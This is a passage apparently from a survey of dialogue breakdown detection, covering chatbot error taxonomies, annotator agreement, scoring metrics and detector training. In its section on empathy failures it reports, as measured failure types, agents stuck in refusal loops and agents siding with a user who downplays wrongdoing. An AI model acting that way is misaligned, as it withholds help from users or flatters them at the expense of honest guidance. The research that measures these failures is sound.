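This is a large improvement. The researchers had designed the scheme on other conversations from the same collections, so they had not fitted it to the test turns. The crowd workers' figure is more reassuring because it comes from ten people without special training, while the experts' figure depends on a single pair.

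"Unclear intention" remained the most troublesome type. In one chat, a user says that it is scary to get used to death, and two turns later the chatbot remarks that watermelons don't grow on trees. Some annotators saw the mention of watermelons as a change of topic and chose "topic transition error". Others sensed a link between death and growing trees but could not see the point of the remark, so they chose "unclear intention". Annotators also confused "unclear intention" with "lack of information" on very short turns, where people differ in how much they can fill in.

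Agreement probably depends partly on the written instructions. In *SafeTalkCoach* (2026), two researchers labelled communication mistakes in simulated health conversations between parents and teenagers, with a kappa of 0.28. After they discussed their disagreements and wrote a definition for each mistake, their kappa on a new sample was 0.70. Each sample had only 12 conversations. The researchers had also just agreed on the definitions in person, while Higashinaka and colleagues' crowd workers had only the manual, so a newcomer working from the written definitions alone might do worse.

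### How the errors changed with the chatbots

Higashinaka and colleagues also had the two experts label ten conversations with each of two newer chatbots, Hobbyist and ILYS-AOBA, which generated their replies with large neural networks. These are the shares of four types among each chatbot's errors:

| Type | DCM (older) | DIT (older) | IRS (older) | Hobbyist (newer) | ILYS-AOBA (newer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
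| Ignore question | 24.4% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| Unclear intention | 33.4% | 17.0% | 45.8% | 9.4% | 20.5% |
| Wrong information | 0.2% | 56.5% | 0.1% | 30.0% | 18.1% |
| Self-contradiction | 2.3% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 27.2% | 12.0% |

The data-driven scheme was based on the errors of DCM, NTT Docomo's chatbot, which almost never gave wrong information. This explains why the scheme had no type for that error. DIT, one of the chatbots in the test, gave wrong information constantly. Higashinaka and colleagues credit the new "wrong information" type with much of the gain in agreement, but among the chatbots tested, it applied often only to DIT. The gain might therefore have been smaller with other chatbots. Separate kappas for each chatbot would have shown how much of the gain depended on DIT, but the paper gives only the combined figures.

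Ten conversations are too few for precise percentages, but the newer chatbots clearly failed differently. They usually answered the question, but then added made-up information or contradicted their earlier statements about themselves.

Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback*, tried the integrated scheme on 1,200 conversations from six datasets, four of which record people talking to people. They never saw some of its types, such as "lack of information", and found errors that it had no type for. These included "attribute errors", where an agent gets a detail such as a date or a price range wrong, and plain factual errors. The scheme's "wrong information" type covers only statements so clearly wrong that the turn is hard to interpret, so it would exclude the museum chatbot's false opening date, which a developer listing everything wrong with an agent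 would want to include.

Petrak and colleagues added these two types to the scheme and merged or dropped others, leaving ten. They then had people label 600 conversations and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

| Conversations | Original scheme | Revised scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Person and chatbot, user's reply resembles a known complaint | 0.89 | 0.91 |
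| Person and chatbot, random | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Two people, reply resembles a known complaint | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Two people, random | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Agreement depended much less on the scheme than on the conversations being annotated. Users tend to tell a chatbot bluntly that it is wrong, and a complaint after the turn makes the error easy to find and name. People are more tactful with each other, and Petrak and colleagues attribute the low agreement on human conversations to this politeness. Without a complaint, agreement on chatbot conversations also falls, to about 0.4. The comparison slightly favours the revised scheme because annotators worked with that one. The researchers then converted their labels to the original scheme and asked for a second judgement only where the revision had merged types.

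### Errors in getting something done

Chat has no task to complete, and the integrated scheme accordingly has no type for an agent that converses well and books the wrong table. For ChatChecker, their tool for testing agents, Mayr and colleagues kept the integrated types and added nine for task-oriented agents:

- Task success: task performance failure, information update failure, clarification failure.
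- Efficiency: redundancy, lack of brevity, lack of clarity.
- Requests outside the agent's domain: failure to recognise them, to communicate that they are out of domain, or to resolve them.

One of their test conversations shows why the additions are useful. An agent for tourists in Cambridge recommends a restaurant called The Pint Shop, and the simulated user asks for a table for two on Friday at 7. The agent asks for the time in another format. After the user supplies it, the agent asks whether the booking is for a restaurant, a hotel or a taxi, and for how many people. The user repeats everything, and the agent says it cannot find The Pint Shop in its database. "Repetition" and "self-contradiction" would describe parts of this, but "information update failure" better describes the agent's main fault of repeatedly losing details it already has.

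Mayr and colleagues did not test whether people can apply the nine types consistently, and some of these types overlap with older ones. For example, an agent that asks twice for the number of guests shows both repetition and redundancy. The researchers instruct a language model to assign the types and let it list every one that fits. This makes the overlap less of a problem for finding faults but a bigger problem for counting them.

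Nourbakhsh and colleagues classify whole failed conversations, using only four categories: contradiction, task drift (the agent leaves the task or mixes it with another), information incompleteness, and state instability (details keep changing). They examined 60 failed conversations from MultiWOZ, a collection of travel and restaurant bookings, choosing 15 for each category with an automatic rule. Incompleteness and instability were hardest to separate, because a booking that is missing details is often also revised repeatedly. Because they sampled each category equally, the 60 conversations cannot show how common each kind of failure is.

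### Failures of empathy and of ethical guidance

An agent can answer every question correctly and still respond badly to someone who is upset or who is talking themselves into something wrong. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme for such conversations. Several of its examples involve a user who broke a vase in a shop and walked out.

| Group | Type | What the agent does |
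|---|---|---|
| Affective misalignment | Refusal looping | Repeats the same refusal whatever the user says |
| Affective misalignment | Escalation mismatch | Stays flat while the user gets angrier |
| Affective misalignment | Superficial empathy | Offers stock sympathy, then carries on regardless |
| Ethical guidance failure | Inconsistent guidance | Calls the damage no big deal, then demands full responsibility |
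| Ethical guidance failure | Collusion with minimization | Agrees that one vase may not matter much |
| Ethical guidance failure | Responsibility deflection gap | Suggests seeing a doctor when the user blames pills for the damage |
| Ethical guidance failure | Shallow moralizing | Praises integrity without addressing the user's situation |
| Cross-dimensional failure | Affective-ethical trade-off | Gives up ethical clarity to be kind, or ignores distress to be strict |

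All the conversations were simulated. Deng and colleagues took 298 conversations from ProsocialDialog, a public dataset, and had GPT-4o write a profile of each user's attitudes and motives. A language model then played that user in a new conversation with each of five models. In half of the runs, it also followed a schedule of rising emotion. The user began with a hesitant account of the situation, became judgemental and then angry, challenged the assistant directly, and finally withdrew. This gave 2,980 conversations, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the types of failure in each one. The table shows the percentage of conversations with at least one failure.

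| Model | Any failure, no schedule | Any failure, rising emotion | Affective, rising emotion | Ethical, rising emotion | Cross-dimensional, rising emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmo-3B | 96.3 | 97.3 | 79.9 | 92.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 90.9 | 95.6 | 86.9 | 67.8 | 85.2 |
| Emotional-llama-8B | 96.6 | 97.0 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.9 | 90.9 | 67.9 | 61.5 | 83.8 |
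| GPT-4o | 64.4 | 76.9 | 55.4 | 55.7 | 67.8 |

Emotional-llama-8B is Llama-3-8B-Instruct with further training for empathy. Without the schedule, it got stuck in repeated refusals in 62% of conversations, compared with 29% for the original model.

These rates are much higher than most people's experience of chatbots would suggest. The simulated users were instructed to be adversarial, and a single lapse anywhere in a conversation counted as a failure. Even conversations that began from harmless situations had a failure rate of 84% without the schedule. The labelling model also did not have to judge whether the user could easily continue, so many of these failures might not be breakdowns in the challenge's sense. The comparison between the two conditions is more informative than the rates, because the users' profiles and the labelling model stayed the same. Rising emotion made GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B-Instruct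 fail in about 12 more conversations per 100. All five models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current agents fail this way.

Deng and colleagues had three people check the automatic labels for 100 conversations, and by majority vote the checkers found 92% of the labels appropriate. Their kappa was 0.26, although each pair agreed on 77% to 89% of the verdicts. Kappa is often low when nearly all verdicts are the same, because chance agreement is then very high. A bigger problem is that the checkers only approved or rejected the model's labels instead of assigning the eight types independently, so their kappa cannot be compared with the 0.567 and 0.488 for the integrated scheme.

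### One conversation under five schemes

Suppose a woman has ordered a cot from a furniture shop. She asks the shop's chatbot to change the delivery address from 9 Park Road to 14 Mill Lane, and asks whether the cot will still come on Friday. The chatbot replies that it has changed the address to Mill Lane and thanks her for choosing the shop. She asks again about Friday, adding that the baby is due at the weekend and she is getting frantic. The chatbot says that it is sorry to hear that, and that the cot will arrive at 9 Park Road on Friday.

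| Scheme | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven | Lack of information, or perhaps no relevance | Contradiction |
| Data-driven | Ignore user question | Contradiction |
| Integrated | I5 Ignore question | I13 Self-contradiction |
| ChatChecker's nine additions | None clearly fits | Information update failure |
| Deng and colleagues | None | Superficial empathy |

Under the theory-driven scheme, annotators could choose more than one category for the first reply, because the agent handled the request and skipped only the question. Annotators using the integrated scheme would have less reason to disagree. For the second reply, "self-contradiction" describes what the customer can see, "information update failure" suggests a cause, and "superficial empathy" describes a fault that would remain even if the address were correct.

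None of the labels shows where the cot is going. If the order still lists Park Road, the agent never made the change, its first reply was false, and its connection with the order system needs repair. If the order lists Mill Lane, the change went through, the second reply was false, and the way the agent reads or reports the address needs repair. A developer has to check the order record as well as the conversation to find out which fault occurred.

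## Scoring a detector when annotators disagree

When 30 people have labelled a turn and disagreed, researchers can reduce the votes to a single correct answer, the gold label, and score the detector against it, or compare the detector's predicted vote shares with the real ones. In the first Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, different teams ranked first under the two methods.

### From votes to a gold label

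The challenge's scoring program uses the label with the most votes as the gold label if its share of the votes reaches a threshold, t. Otherwise, the gold label is NB. The organisers set t at 0.5, so with 30 annotators a turn needed at least 15 votes for B to count as B.

Suppose 30% of the annotators choose NB, 30% PB and 40% B. B has the most votes but falls short of half, so the gold label is NB, although 70% of the annotators saw at least a possible breakdown. If a detector flags this turn, the program counts that as a mistake.

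Funakoshi, Higashinaka and colleagues (2016) give a real example in *対話破綻検出チャレンジにおける対話破綻データと破綻検出結果の分析*, a Japanese analysis of the challenge's data and results. A user says hello and asks the chatbot's name, and the chatbot replies by asking whether the user lives with family. The votes were 5 NB, 14 PB and 11 B, yet NB became the gold label. They explain that the threshold was meant to keep turns with low agreement out of the set of breakdowns that detectors had to find. They warn against using the resulting labels carelessly for training, or for any analysis that includes the NB turns, and recommend the plain majority label or the vote shares instead. They also point out that NB is not an absurd label here, since the user could drop the question and talk about family. The reply breaks a conversational norm but doesn't make the conversation hard to continue, and the challenge's definition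 doesn't settle such cases.

One person checked 800 gold labels for Funakoshi and colleagues and objected to only 32 (4%). Judging by the vote counts, though, the rule seems to obscure a lot of disagreement. On the 500 turns that the Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge organisers used to demonstrate their scoring program, the rule gives 315 NB, 17 PB and 168 B. When the program pools the PB and B votes, it counts 387 breakdowns, so for 202 of the 315 turns labelled NB, at least half of the annotators had chosen PB or B.

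The rule also makes some labels depend on a single vote. In the challenge's test set, 27 of the 198 turns with the gold label B had exactly 15 votes for B. With one fewer vote for B, most of these would have been labeled NB rather than PB, because PB also needs 15 votes of its own.

Merging PB and B before applying the threshold avoids these problems. In the 30/30/40 example, the merged share is 70%, so the turn counts as a breakdown. But a turn that everyone finds slightly awkward then gets the same label as one that leaves everyone stuck. That may be fine for a filter that can easily replace any doubtful reply, but an agent that transfers callers to a human probably needs a separate B label. Merging also raises the base rate from 34% to 77% on the 500 demonstration turns, so F1 scores for B alone and for the merged class are not comparable.

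### Comparing vote shares

The challenge's other measures need no gold label. Let $p_i$ be the share of annotators who chose label $i$, $q_i$ the share that the detector predicted, and $m_i$ the midpoint between them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) also uses to compare human and model labels, is

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

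The mean squared error for three labels is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence and mean squared error are both 0 for a perfect prediction, and a detector's score on each is the average over all turns. Suppose the annotators' shares for NB, PB and B are (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the detector predicts (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). The midpoint is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). With natural logarithms, the two sums in the divergence are 0.039 and 0.030, and their average is about 0.035. The mean squared error is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.027. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence would be 0.050, so researchers have to state which base they used.

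If another detector predicts (0, 0, 1) for the same turn, it also chooses B, the majority label, but its divergence is 0.117 and its squared error is 0.047. These measures penalise certainty where annotators disagree. They also require a detector that predicts vote shares, which is why Mayr and colleagues left them out of their evaluation of ChatChecker.

A divergence of 0.035 is hard to interpret without other divergences to compare it with. The study of parliamentary debates provides a comparison for its models by also measuring the divergence between groups of human annotators. For its detailed categories, this was 0.35, compared with 0.39 between a group of models and the humans, and 0.69 for a randomised baseline. The models were therefore almost as close to the humans as the humans were to each other. Researchers could measure human divergence on breakdown labels by splitting the 30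 annotators of each turn into two groups of 15.

Neither formula accounts for the order of the labels. If every annotator chose B, a detector that is certain of PB gets the same score as one that is certain of NB, although PB is closer to B. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, used the Wasserstein distance for ordered ratings. This is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each share moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves. In the example, the distance would be 1 for the detector that is certain of PB and 2 for the one that is certain of NB.

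*Selection of Evaluation Metrics for Dialogue Breakdown Detection* (Tsunomori, Higashinaka and colleagues, 2020) compared measures on the entries to the third challenge, looking for ones that ranked the entries stably and could tell them apart. RSNOD, which takes the order of the labels into account, did well in both English and Japanese, while mean squared error was suitable for Japanese. DBDC4's *evaluation metrics* page emphasises mean squared error. A stable ranking is useful but does not show that the top detector would improve an agent. The organisers of the first challenge planned to test this by building agents around the detectors.

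Vote shares also include careless votes. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's errors fall on votes that are unusual for the person who cast them, since these are the most likely to be inconsistent. For breakdowns, this would mean distinguishing between a B from an annotator who rarely uses that label and a B from one who uses it constantly. This check requires a record of who cast each vote.

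### The results of the first challenge

The six teams submitted 15 sets of results, called runs. The table shows a selection, along with the organisers' own word-based program.

| Run | Accuracy, three labels | F1, B alone | F1, PB and B merged | Divergence, three labels | Squared error, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' program | 0.481 | 0.197 | 0.693 | 0.399 | 0.212 |
| Team 1, run 2 | 0.628 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.375 | 0.200 |
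| Team 2, run 1 | 0.643 | 0.444 | 0.502 | 0.118 | 0.069 |
| Team 5, run 2 | 0.477 | 0.468 | 0.796 | 0.394 | 0.204 |
| Team 5, run 3 | 0.442 | 0.440 | 0.798 | 0.395 | 0.208 |
| Team 6, run 1 | 0.631 | 0.148 | 0.240 | 0.105 | 0.060 |

Team 5 had the best F1 on both versions of the task, but its divergence from the annotators' vote shares was hardly better than that of the organisers' program. Team 6 matched the vote shares best, but its F1 was 0.240 with the labels merged. Higashinaka and colleagues noted this mismatch and did not settle which measure to use.

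The way detectors turn probabilities into labels may explain part of this. If a detector predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), its most likely label is NB, even though it predicts that 60% of annotators will see a possible or definite breakdown. Team 6's run flagged only 81 turns, 75 of them correctly, so it may have left many turns like this unflagged. A developer could have applied a different alarm threshold to the run's predicted shares. As submitted, Team 5's detector was more useful for finding most of the breakdowns if many false alarms were acceptable.

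Accuracy was the least informative measure. Team 1's second run flagged only seven turns in the test set but still had higher accuracy than Team 5, because the threshold rule had made NB the gold label for most turns.

The mismatch does not always occur. In the fifth challenge, Ng and colleagues beat the next best entry on all three kinds of measure, by 12% in accuracy, 0.135 in F1 on B and 0.02 in divergence.

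Agreement among annotators was also a poor predictor of which breakdowns were easy for the detectors. Among the 198 turns with gold label B, Funakoshi and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.127 between annotator disagreement and the number of runs that got the turn right. Only 30 of these turns were recognised by at least half of the runs, and nine were not recognised by any run.

### Always answering "breakdown"

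An F1 of 0.798 sounds good, but breakdowns were very common in the test data. A detector that answers "breakdown" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, $p$, so its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by labelling everything positive.

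Choi and colleagues give the majority labels for the English test set of the third challenge as 756 NB, 456 PB and 788 B. With PB and B merged, the base rate is 1,244/2,000, or 62%, and always answering "breakdown" has an F1 of about 0.77. For B alone, the base rate is 39%, and always answering "B" has an F1 of 0.57. The four detectors they compared on this set had F1 scores on B between 0.349 and 0.475. Their own detector scored highest, but its precision of 0.374 was below the base rate, which would mean it was less precise than flagging turns at random. More likely, the scoring used different gold labels, perhaps set with the 0.5 threshold, that marked fewer turns as B. Reporting the base rate with the scores would have shown whether this was the case.

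The published precision and recall figures for the first challenge imply that 543 of the 880 turns were breakdowns when PB and B are merged. The 880 turns include 80 opening prompts, which come before the user speaks and are easy to recognise as sound. The table compares the runs with two detectors that ignore the text. One flags every turn, and the other flags every turn except the opening prompts. The second detector's figures assume that no opening prompt had a gold label of breakdown.

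| Detector | F1, breakdowns | F1, sound turns | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 5, run 3 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 85% | 45% |
| Organisers' program | 0.69 | 0.61 | 63% | 30% |
| Team 2, run 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 36% | 12% |
| Team 6, run 1 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 14% | 2% |
| Flags everything | 0.76 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Flags all but the prompts | 0.81 | 0.38 | 100% | 76% |

The last detector beats every team on merged F1, the challenge's headline figure. Team 5's run was still clearly better, with a higher F1 for sound turns and a lower false positive rate.

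Distribution measures need a baseline too. A simple one predicts NB for every opening prompt and the average vote shares for every reply. Its mean squared error can only be estimated from the published label shares and kappa, but the estimate comes to about 0.05, lower than Team 6's 0.060. This is plausible because the entrants trained mainly on the older chats, which had a much higher share of NB labels. The small development set, labeled by the public, would have given the baseline nearly the right averages.

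### What to report

A report on a breakdown detector should give:

- the gold-label rule and the base rate it produces;
- F1 for breakdowns and for sound turns, beside the F1 of always answering "breakdown";
- the false positive rate, along with recall;
- calibration against the annotators' votes;
- confidence intervals for all of these.

Readers can use recall and the false positive rate to work out how a detector would perform at another base rate, provided the conversations are otherwise similar. Suppose an agent causes breakdowns in 50 of 1,000 turns. A detector with the rates of Team 5's third run would catch about 42 of them and wrongly flag about 426 of the other 950. Fewer than one in ten of its flags would be correct. It would flag 47% of all turns, so the developer couldn't use that share to estimate the agent's breakdown rate, which is 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge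 Evaluations* (2025) describes the same bias in language models that grade other models' answers. It recommends estimating the grader's error rates on examples that people have also judged.

Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping predictions with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) shows why this fails with majority labels. If 70% of annotators call each turn in a set a breakdown, a detector that gives every turn a probability of 0.7 has predicted the votes perfectly. But the majority label is "breakdown" every time, so the standard calculation compares 70% confidence with 100% accuracy and gives a calibration error of 30 percentage points. For breakdowns, it is better to compare the detector's probability with the share of annotators who chose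 PB or B.

Confidence intervals show how much a score might change with another sample of conversations. Team 5's false positive rate of 45% comes from 337 sound turns, which would give a 95% interval of about five points either way if the turns were independent. But turns in the same conversation are related, because they share a user and, in the first challenge, the same 30 annotators. A strict group of annotators can make all ten replies in a conversation look worse. Researchers can allow for this by drawing whole conversations at random from the test set, with repeats, until they have as many as the test set contains, and then recalculating the score. The middle 95% of the scores from 1,000 such draws is a reasonable interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that authors should state which sources of randomness an interval covers, since a language model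 may also give different verdicts when run again on the same conversations. To compare two detectors, researchers should calculate the difference between their scores in each draw, because both are scored on the same easy and difficult conversations.

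## Training a detector on labelled conversations

A developer who has labelled conversations must decide what input the detector will use, what kind of model to train, and whether other data can make up for a shortage of labels. Labels are usually scarce. For example, the English track of the fifth Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge (DBDC5) has only 2,110 turns for training. The biggest advance therefore came from language models pretrained on other data.

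Early detectors had to learn nearly everything from the labelled turns. The challenge organisers' word-based program is a conditional random field, a statistical model that learns how strongly each word indicates each label and which labels tend to follow one another. Recurrent networks, the usual choice a few years later, read the words in order and keep a running summary, so an early turn can still affect the label given to a late one.

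On the DBDC5 English test, the conditional random field had an accuracy of 58.7% and an F1 on B of 0.69. The winning entry, by Ng and colleagues, used a pretrained encoder and had an accuracy of 73.9% and an F1 on B of 0.78. If B was as common in the test set as in the training data, a detector that always predicted B would have had an accuracy of about 57% and an F1 of 0.72, so the conditional random field had learned very little that was useful.

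### How a pretrained encoder judges a turn

An encoder is a network that turns text into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what each word means in its context. Ng and colleagues used BERT, an encoder trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Its developers hid some of the words and trained the network to fill them in, which required it to learn grammar and much about which statements go together. RoBERTa is a later encoder of the same kind, and XLM-R is a version for many languages.

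The plain detector that Lin and Ng used as their point of comparison works like this:

1. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and joins them into one sequence: a start marker, the history, a separator, and the agent's turn to be judged.
2. The encoder gives every token a vector of 1,024 numbers. In each layer of the network, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with information from all the others. In the shopping conversation, the word "somebody" in the last turn can thus be affected by "alone" in the first.
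3. The vector at the start marker, $h$, stands for the whole sequence. Two small layers turn it into one score per label: $g = W_2 \tanh(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$.
4. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1: $\hat{y}_c = e^{g_c} / \sum_k e^{g_k}$.

Scores of 1, 0 and 2 for NB, PB and B, for example, become shares of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. Training adjusts the two small layers and the encoder until these shares come close to the annotators' votes. Ng and colleagues likewise trained on the votes instead of the majority label, so a turn that eight of 15 people called B had a different training target from a turn that all 15 called B.

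Accuracy depends a good deal on the size of the encoder. When Lin and Ng replaced the base version with the large one, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.0% in English and from 70.6% to 73.2% in Japanese. Adding a module from an earlier detector, which compares the history with the last turn, raised accuracy by only another 0.2 points in English and 0.8 in Japanese.

How much history a detector needs is less clear. Ng and colleagues gave theirs only the user's last message and the agent's reply, so it could not detect the contradiction about shopping. Lin and Ng included the history, with the whole input limited to 256 tokens. Their base-sized encoder still scored slightly lower than Ng and colleagues' entry, which had extra training data. The two detectors differ in too many other ways to tell how much the history helped. History may matter more for newer agents, which contradict themselves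 more often.

### Learning from unlabelled text

Ng and colleagues first continued BERT's pretraining on unlabelled Reddit comments, pairing each comment with a reply, just as the detector's input would later pair a user's message with the agent's turn. They then created new training examples with SSMBA, which hides some words in a labelled pair and uses the encoder to fill the gaps, often with different words. Because changing a word can repair a bad reply or spoil a good one, they used a detector trained on the original examples to label each new pair afresh.

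They measured each step on data from the fourth challenge:

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained on Reddit alone | 66.1% |
| BERT | 73.2% |
| BERT with further pretraining on Reddit | 74.1% |
| The same, with SSMBA examples | 75.0% |
| The four best models combined | 75.5% |

The low score in the first row suggests that Reddit is a poor substitute for books and Wikipedia, though a useful supplement. The later gains are small, and with about 2,000 test turns, sampling error alone is roughly two points either way for a single score. Comparing detectors on the same turns reduces that error, but a gain of 0.9 points is still weak evidence that either method works.

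Ng and colleagues also report that their plain BERT detector beat a 2019 BERT entry by 13 points, and suggest that its simpler design may explain the gap. The labels had probably changed as well, since the training labels they describe contain hardly any PB, as in the second round of annotation. The scarcity of PB makes the task easier.

### Two teachers and a student

Lin and Ng took their unlabelled turns from other chatbot conversations. Their method, known as S2T2, has two trained detectors, the teachers, label these turns for a third, the student. In English it runs as follows:

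1. The gold teacher trains on the 2,110 labelled turns.
2. The program makes six copies of each labelled example and hides 25% of the tokens in each copy. The masked teacher trains on these copies, which keep their original labels.
3. The program also makes six copies of each of the 6,150 unlabelled examples, this time hiding 15% of the tokens, and both teachers predict the vote shares for every copy.
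4. The student trains on the labelled turns and the newly labelled copies together. It takes over the gold teacher's encoder unchanged, and only its final layers learn.

The gold teacher's encoder was pretrained on text with masked words, but its training in breakdown detection used only complete text. The masked teacher learns to detect breakdowns from masked text. Its training copies have more words masked than the copies it will label, which should make its predictions on the latter more confident.

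Teachers and student all minimise the same loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SCL}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, which grows as the detector gives less probability to the correct label. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}}$ is the mean squared error between predicted and actual vote shares. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SCL}}$, the supervised contrastive loss, compares the summary vectors of turns that the program processes together in a batch. For turn $i$ it is

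$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{n_i - 1}\sum_{j} \log \frac{e^{h_i \cdot h_j}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{h_i \cdot h_k}}$$

where $j$ runs over the other turns in the batch with the same majority label, and $n_i$ is the number of turns with that label, including $i$. The loss falls when turns with the same label have similar vectors and turns with different labels do not.

The loss weights make the detector learn mainly to match the annotators' vote shares. Suppose those shares are (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and an untrained detector predicts a third for each label. The cross-entropy is 1.10 but adds only 0.011 to the loss, while the squared error is 0.069 and adds the full 0.069.

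For the first round of labels, the program combines the two teachers' predictions:

$$\hat{y} = \gamma\,\hat{y}_{\mathrm{gold}} + (1-\gamma)\,\hat{y}_{\mathrm{masked}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

After each round of training, the student's own predictions replace the gold teacher's, with a weight that grows from round to round:

$$\hat{y} = 0.5\left[(1+\lambda)\,\hat{y}_{\mathrm{student}} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{y}_{\mathrm{masked}}\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{i}{N}$$

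Here $i$ is the round number and $N$ is 5. If the gold teacher gives a turn a B share of 0.4 and the masked teacher gives it 0.6, the student first trains on 0.5. Suppose the student then predicts 0.7. After round one, $\lambda$ is 0.2, the student's weight is 0.6, and the new target is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.66. By the last update, the student's weight is 0.9. A student that learns from its own predictions can become more confident in its mistakes. The original labelled turns stay in the training set in every round, and Lin and Ng kept the version from each round that did best on separate development data.

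| Detector | Accuracy, English | F1 on B, English | Accuracy, Japanese | F1 on B, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain encoder, base | 0.721 | 0.765 | 0.706 | 0.659 |
| Plain encoder, large | 0.750 | 0.797 | 0.732 | 0.650 |
| MixText | 0.757 | 0.805 | 0.743 | 0.715 |
| S2T2, no gaps in the unlabelled turns | 0.759 | 0.803 | 0.747 | 0.721 |
| S2T2 | 0.779 | 0.824 | 0.767 | 0.754 |

Lin and Ng also ran MixText, an existing method for learning from unlabelled text, on the same data. S2T2 was more accurate than every alternative they tested, and the differences were statistically significant. On the English data, it classified about 56 more of the 1,940 test turns correctly than the plain large encoder did. Moving to the large encoder had produced the same gain, but S2T2 adds work only during training, so the finished student is no bigger or slower than the plain detector.

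Most of the improvement remained without the second, masked teacher, which gives the method its name. With one teacher and the unlabelled turns, accuracy was still 76.9% in English and 75.9% in Japanese, so these produced about two thirds of the English gain and three quarters of the Japanese one. Leaving all the words in the unlabelled turns unmasked lowered accuracy by two points in each language, twice the English drop from removing the masked teacher. Masking words in these turns may stop the student from relying too heavily on single words.

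Lin and Ng also tried the method on deciding whether a question follows up on an earlier conversation, a task with far more labelled examples (126,632). It raised the average F1 over the two classes from 84.9 to 86.5 on the main test set. Unlabelled data can therefore help even when labels are plentiful, though the gain is smaller.

### Reading codes instead of words

The public version of BETOLD, the dataset of phone-repair calls, contains no words, so instead of using a pretrained encoder, Terragni and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind BERT and RoBERTa, from scratch. It represents each turn as the sum of learned vectors for the speaker, the intent and each kind of detail mentioned. Another vector marks the turn's position in the call. After three layers of attention, the network averages the results and outputs the probability that the call will fail. Because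 failed calls were less common, mistakes on them counted three times as much in training.

| What the detector reads | F1, failed calls | F1, other calls |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of detail only | 0.707 | 0.867 |
| Intents only | 0.727 | 0.877 |
| Intents, details and speaker | 0.744 | 0.879 |
| The original words | 0.798 | 0.903 |

The detector's F1 score is five points lower without the text than with it, a gap well beyond the variation between training runs. Terragni and colleagues call the two results comparable, and the codes do preserve most of the information useful for detection. The F1 scores imply accuracies of roughly 84% without the text and 87% with it.

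They also traced the predicted probability of failure through individual calls. In one failed call, it was 0.27 when the agent first proposed a date. It jumped to 0.92 after the caller refused, asked for another time, and was told it was unavailable. In a successful call, the detector raised a false alarm as soon as the agent proposed a date. Many failures happen around that step, and the detector had apparently learned to treat the step itself as a sign of failure.

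In both calls the probability usually dropped to almost nothing after the caller spoke. Terragni and colleagues suggest that callers seldom hang up right after replying, and the way they prepared the data may also be part of the reason. They cut calls that ended in a request for a human just before the request, which would normally leave an agent's turn at the end. They cut successful calls at random, so about half of those should end on a caller's turn. If every failed call ended on an agent's turn, a rule that flagged all calls ending that way would have a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Cutting successful calls only after an agent's turn would remove this clue and show how much of the 0.744 depends on it.

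### Adding the sound of the call

Some problems in telephone calls don't show up in either the words or the codes. A person reading out a long reference number may pause halfway, and an agent that mistakes the pause for the end of the number will talk over the rest. In a transcript, this can look like a short answer followed by a reasonable next question.

In *Multimodal Contextual Dialogue Breakdown Detection for Conversational AI Models*, Miah, Schnaithmann and colleagues (2024) trained a detector, MultConDB, on text and audio from phone calls made by Infinitus, a company whose agent calls insurers to check whether a patient's policy covers a drug. They defined a breakdown as a turn at which a human had to step in because the agent had left its procedure, made a critical mistake or frustrated the person on the line.

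MultConDB encodes the transcript with RoBERTa and up to 15 seconds of audio per turn with Wav2Vec2, a pretrained speech encoder. One branch of the network processes the text, another processes the audio, and a third combines the two. Each branch takes recent turns into account, and a final layer uses all three to classify the current turn. This takes 0.06 seconds, fast enough for a live call.

| Detector | Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
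|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Text | 39.8% | 65.3% | 49.4 |
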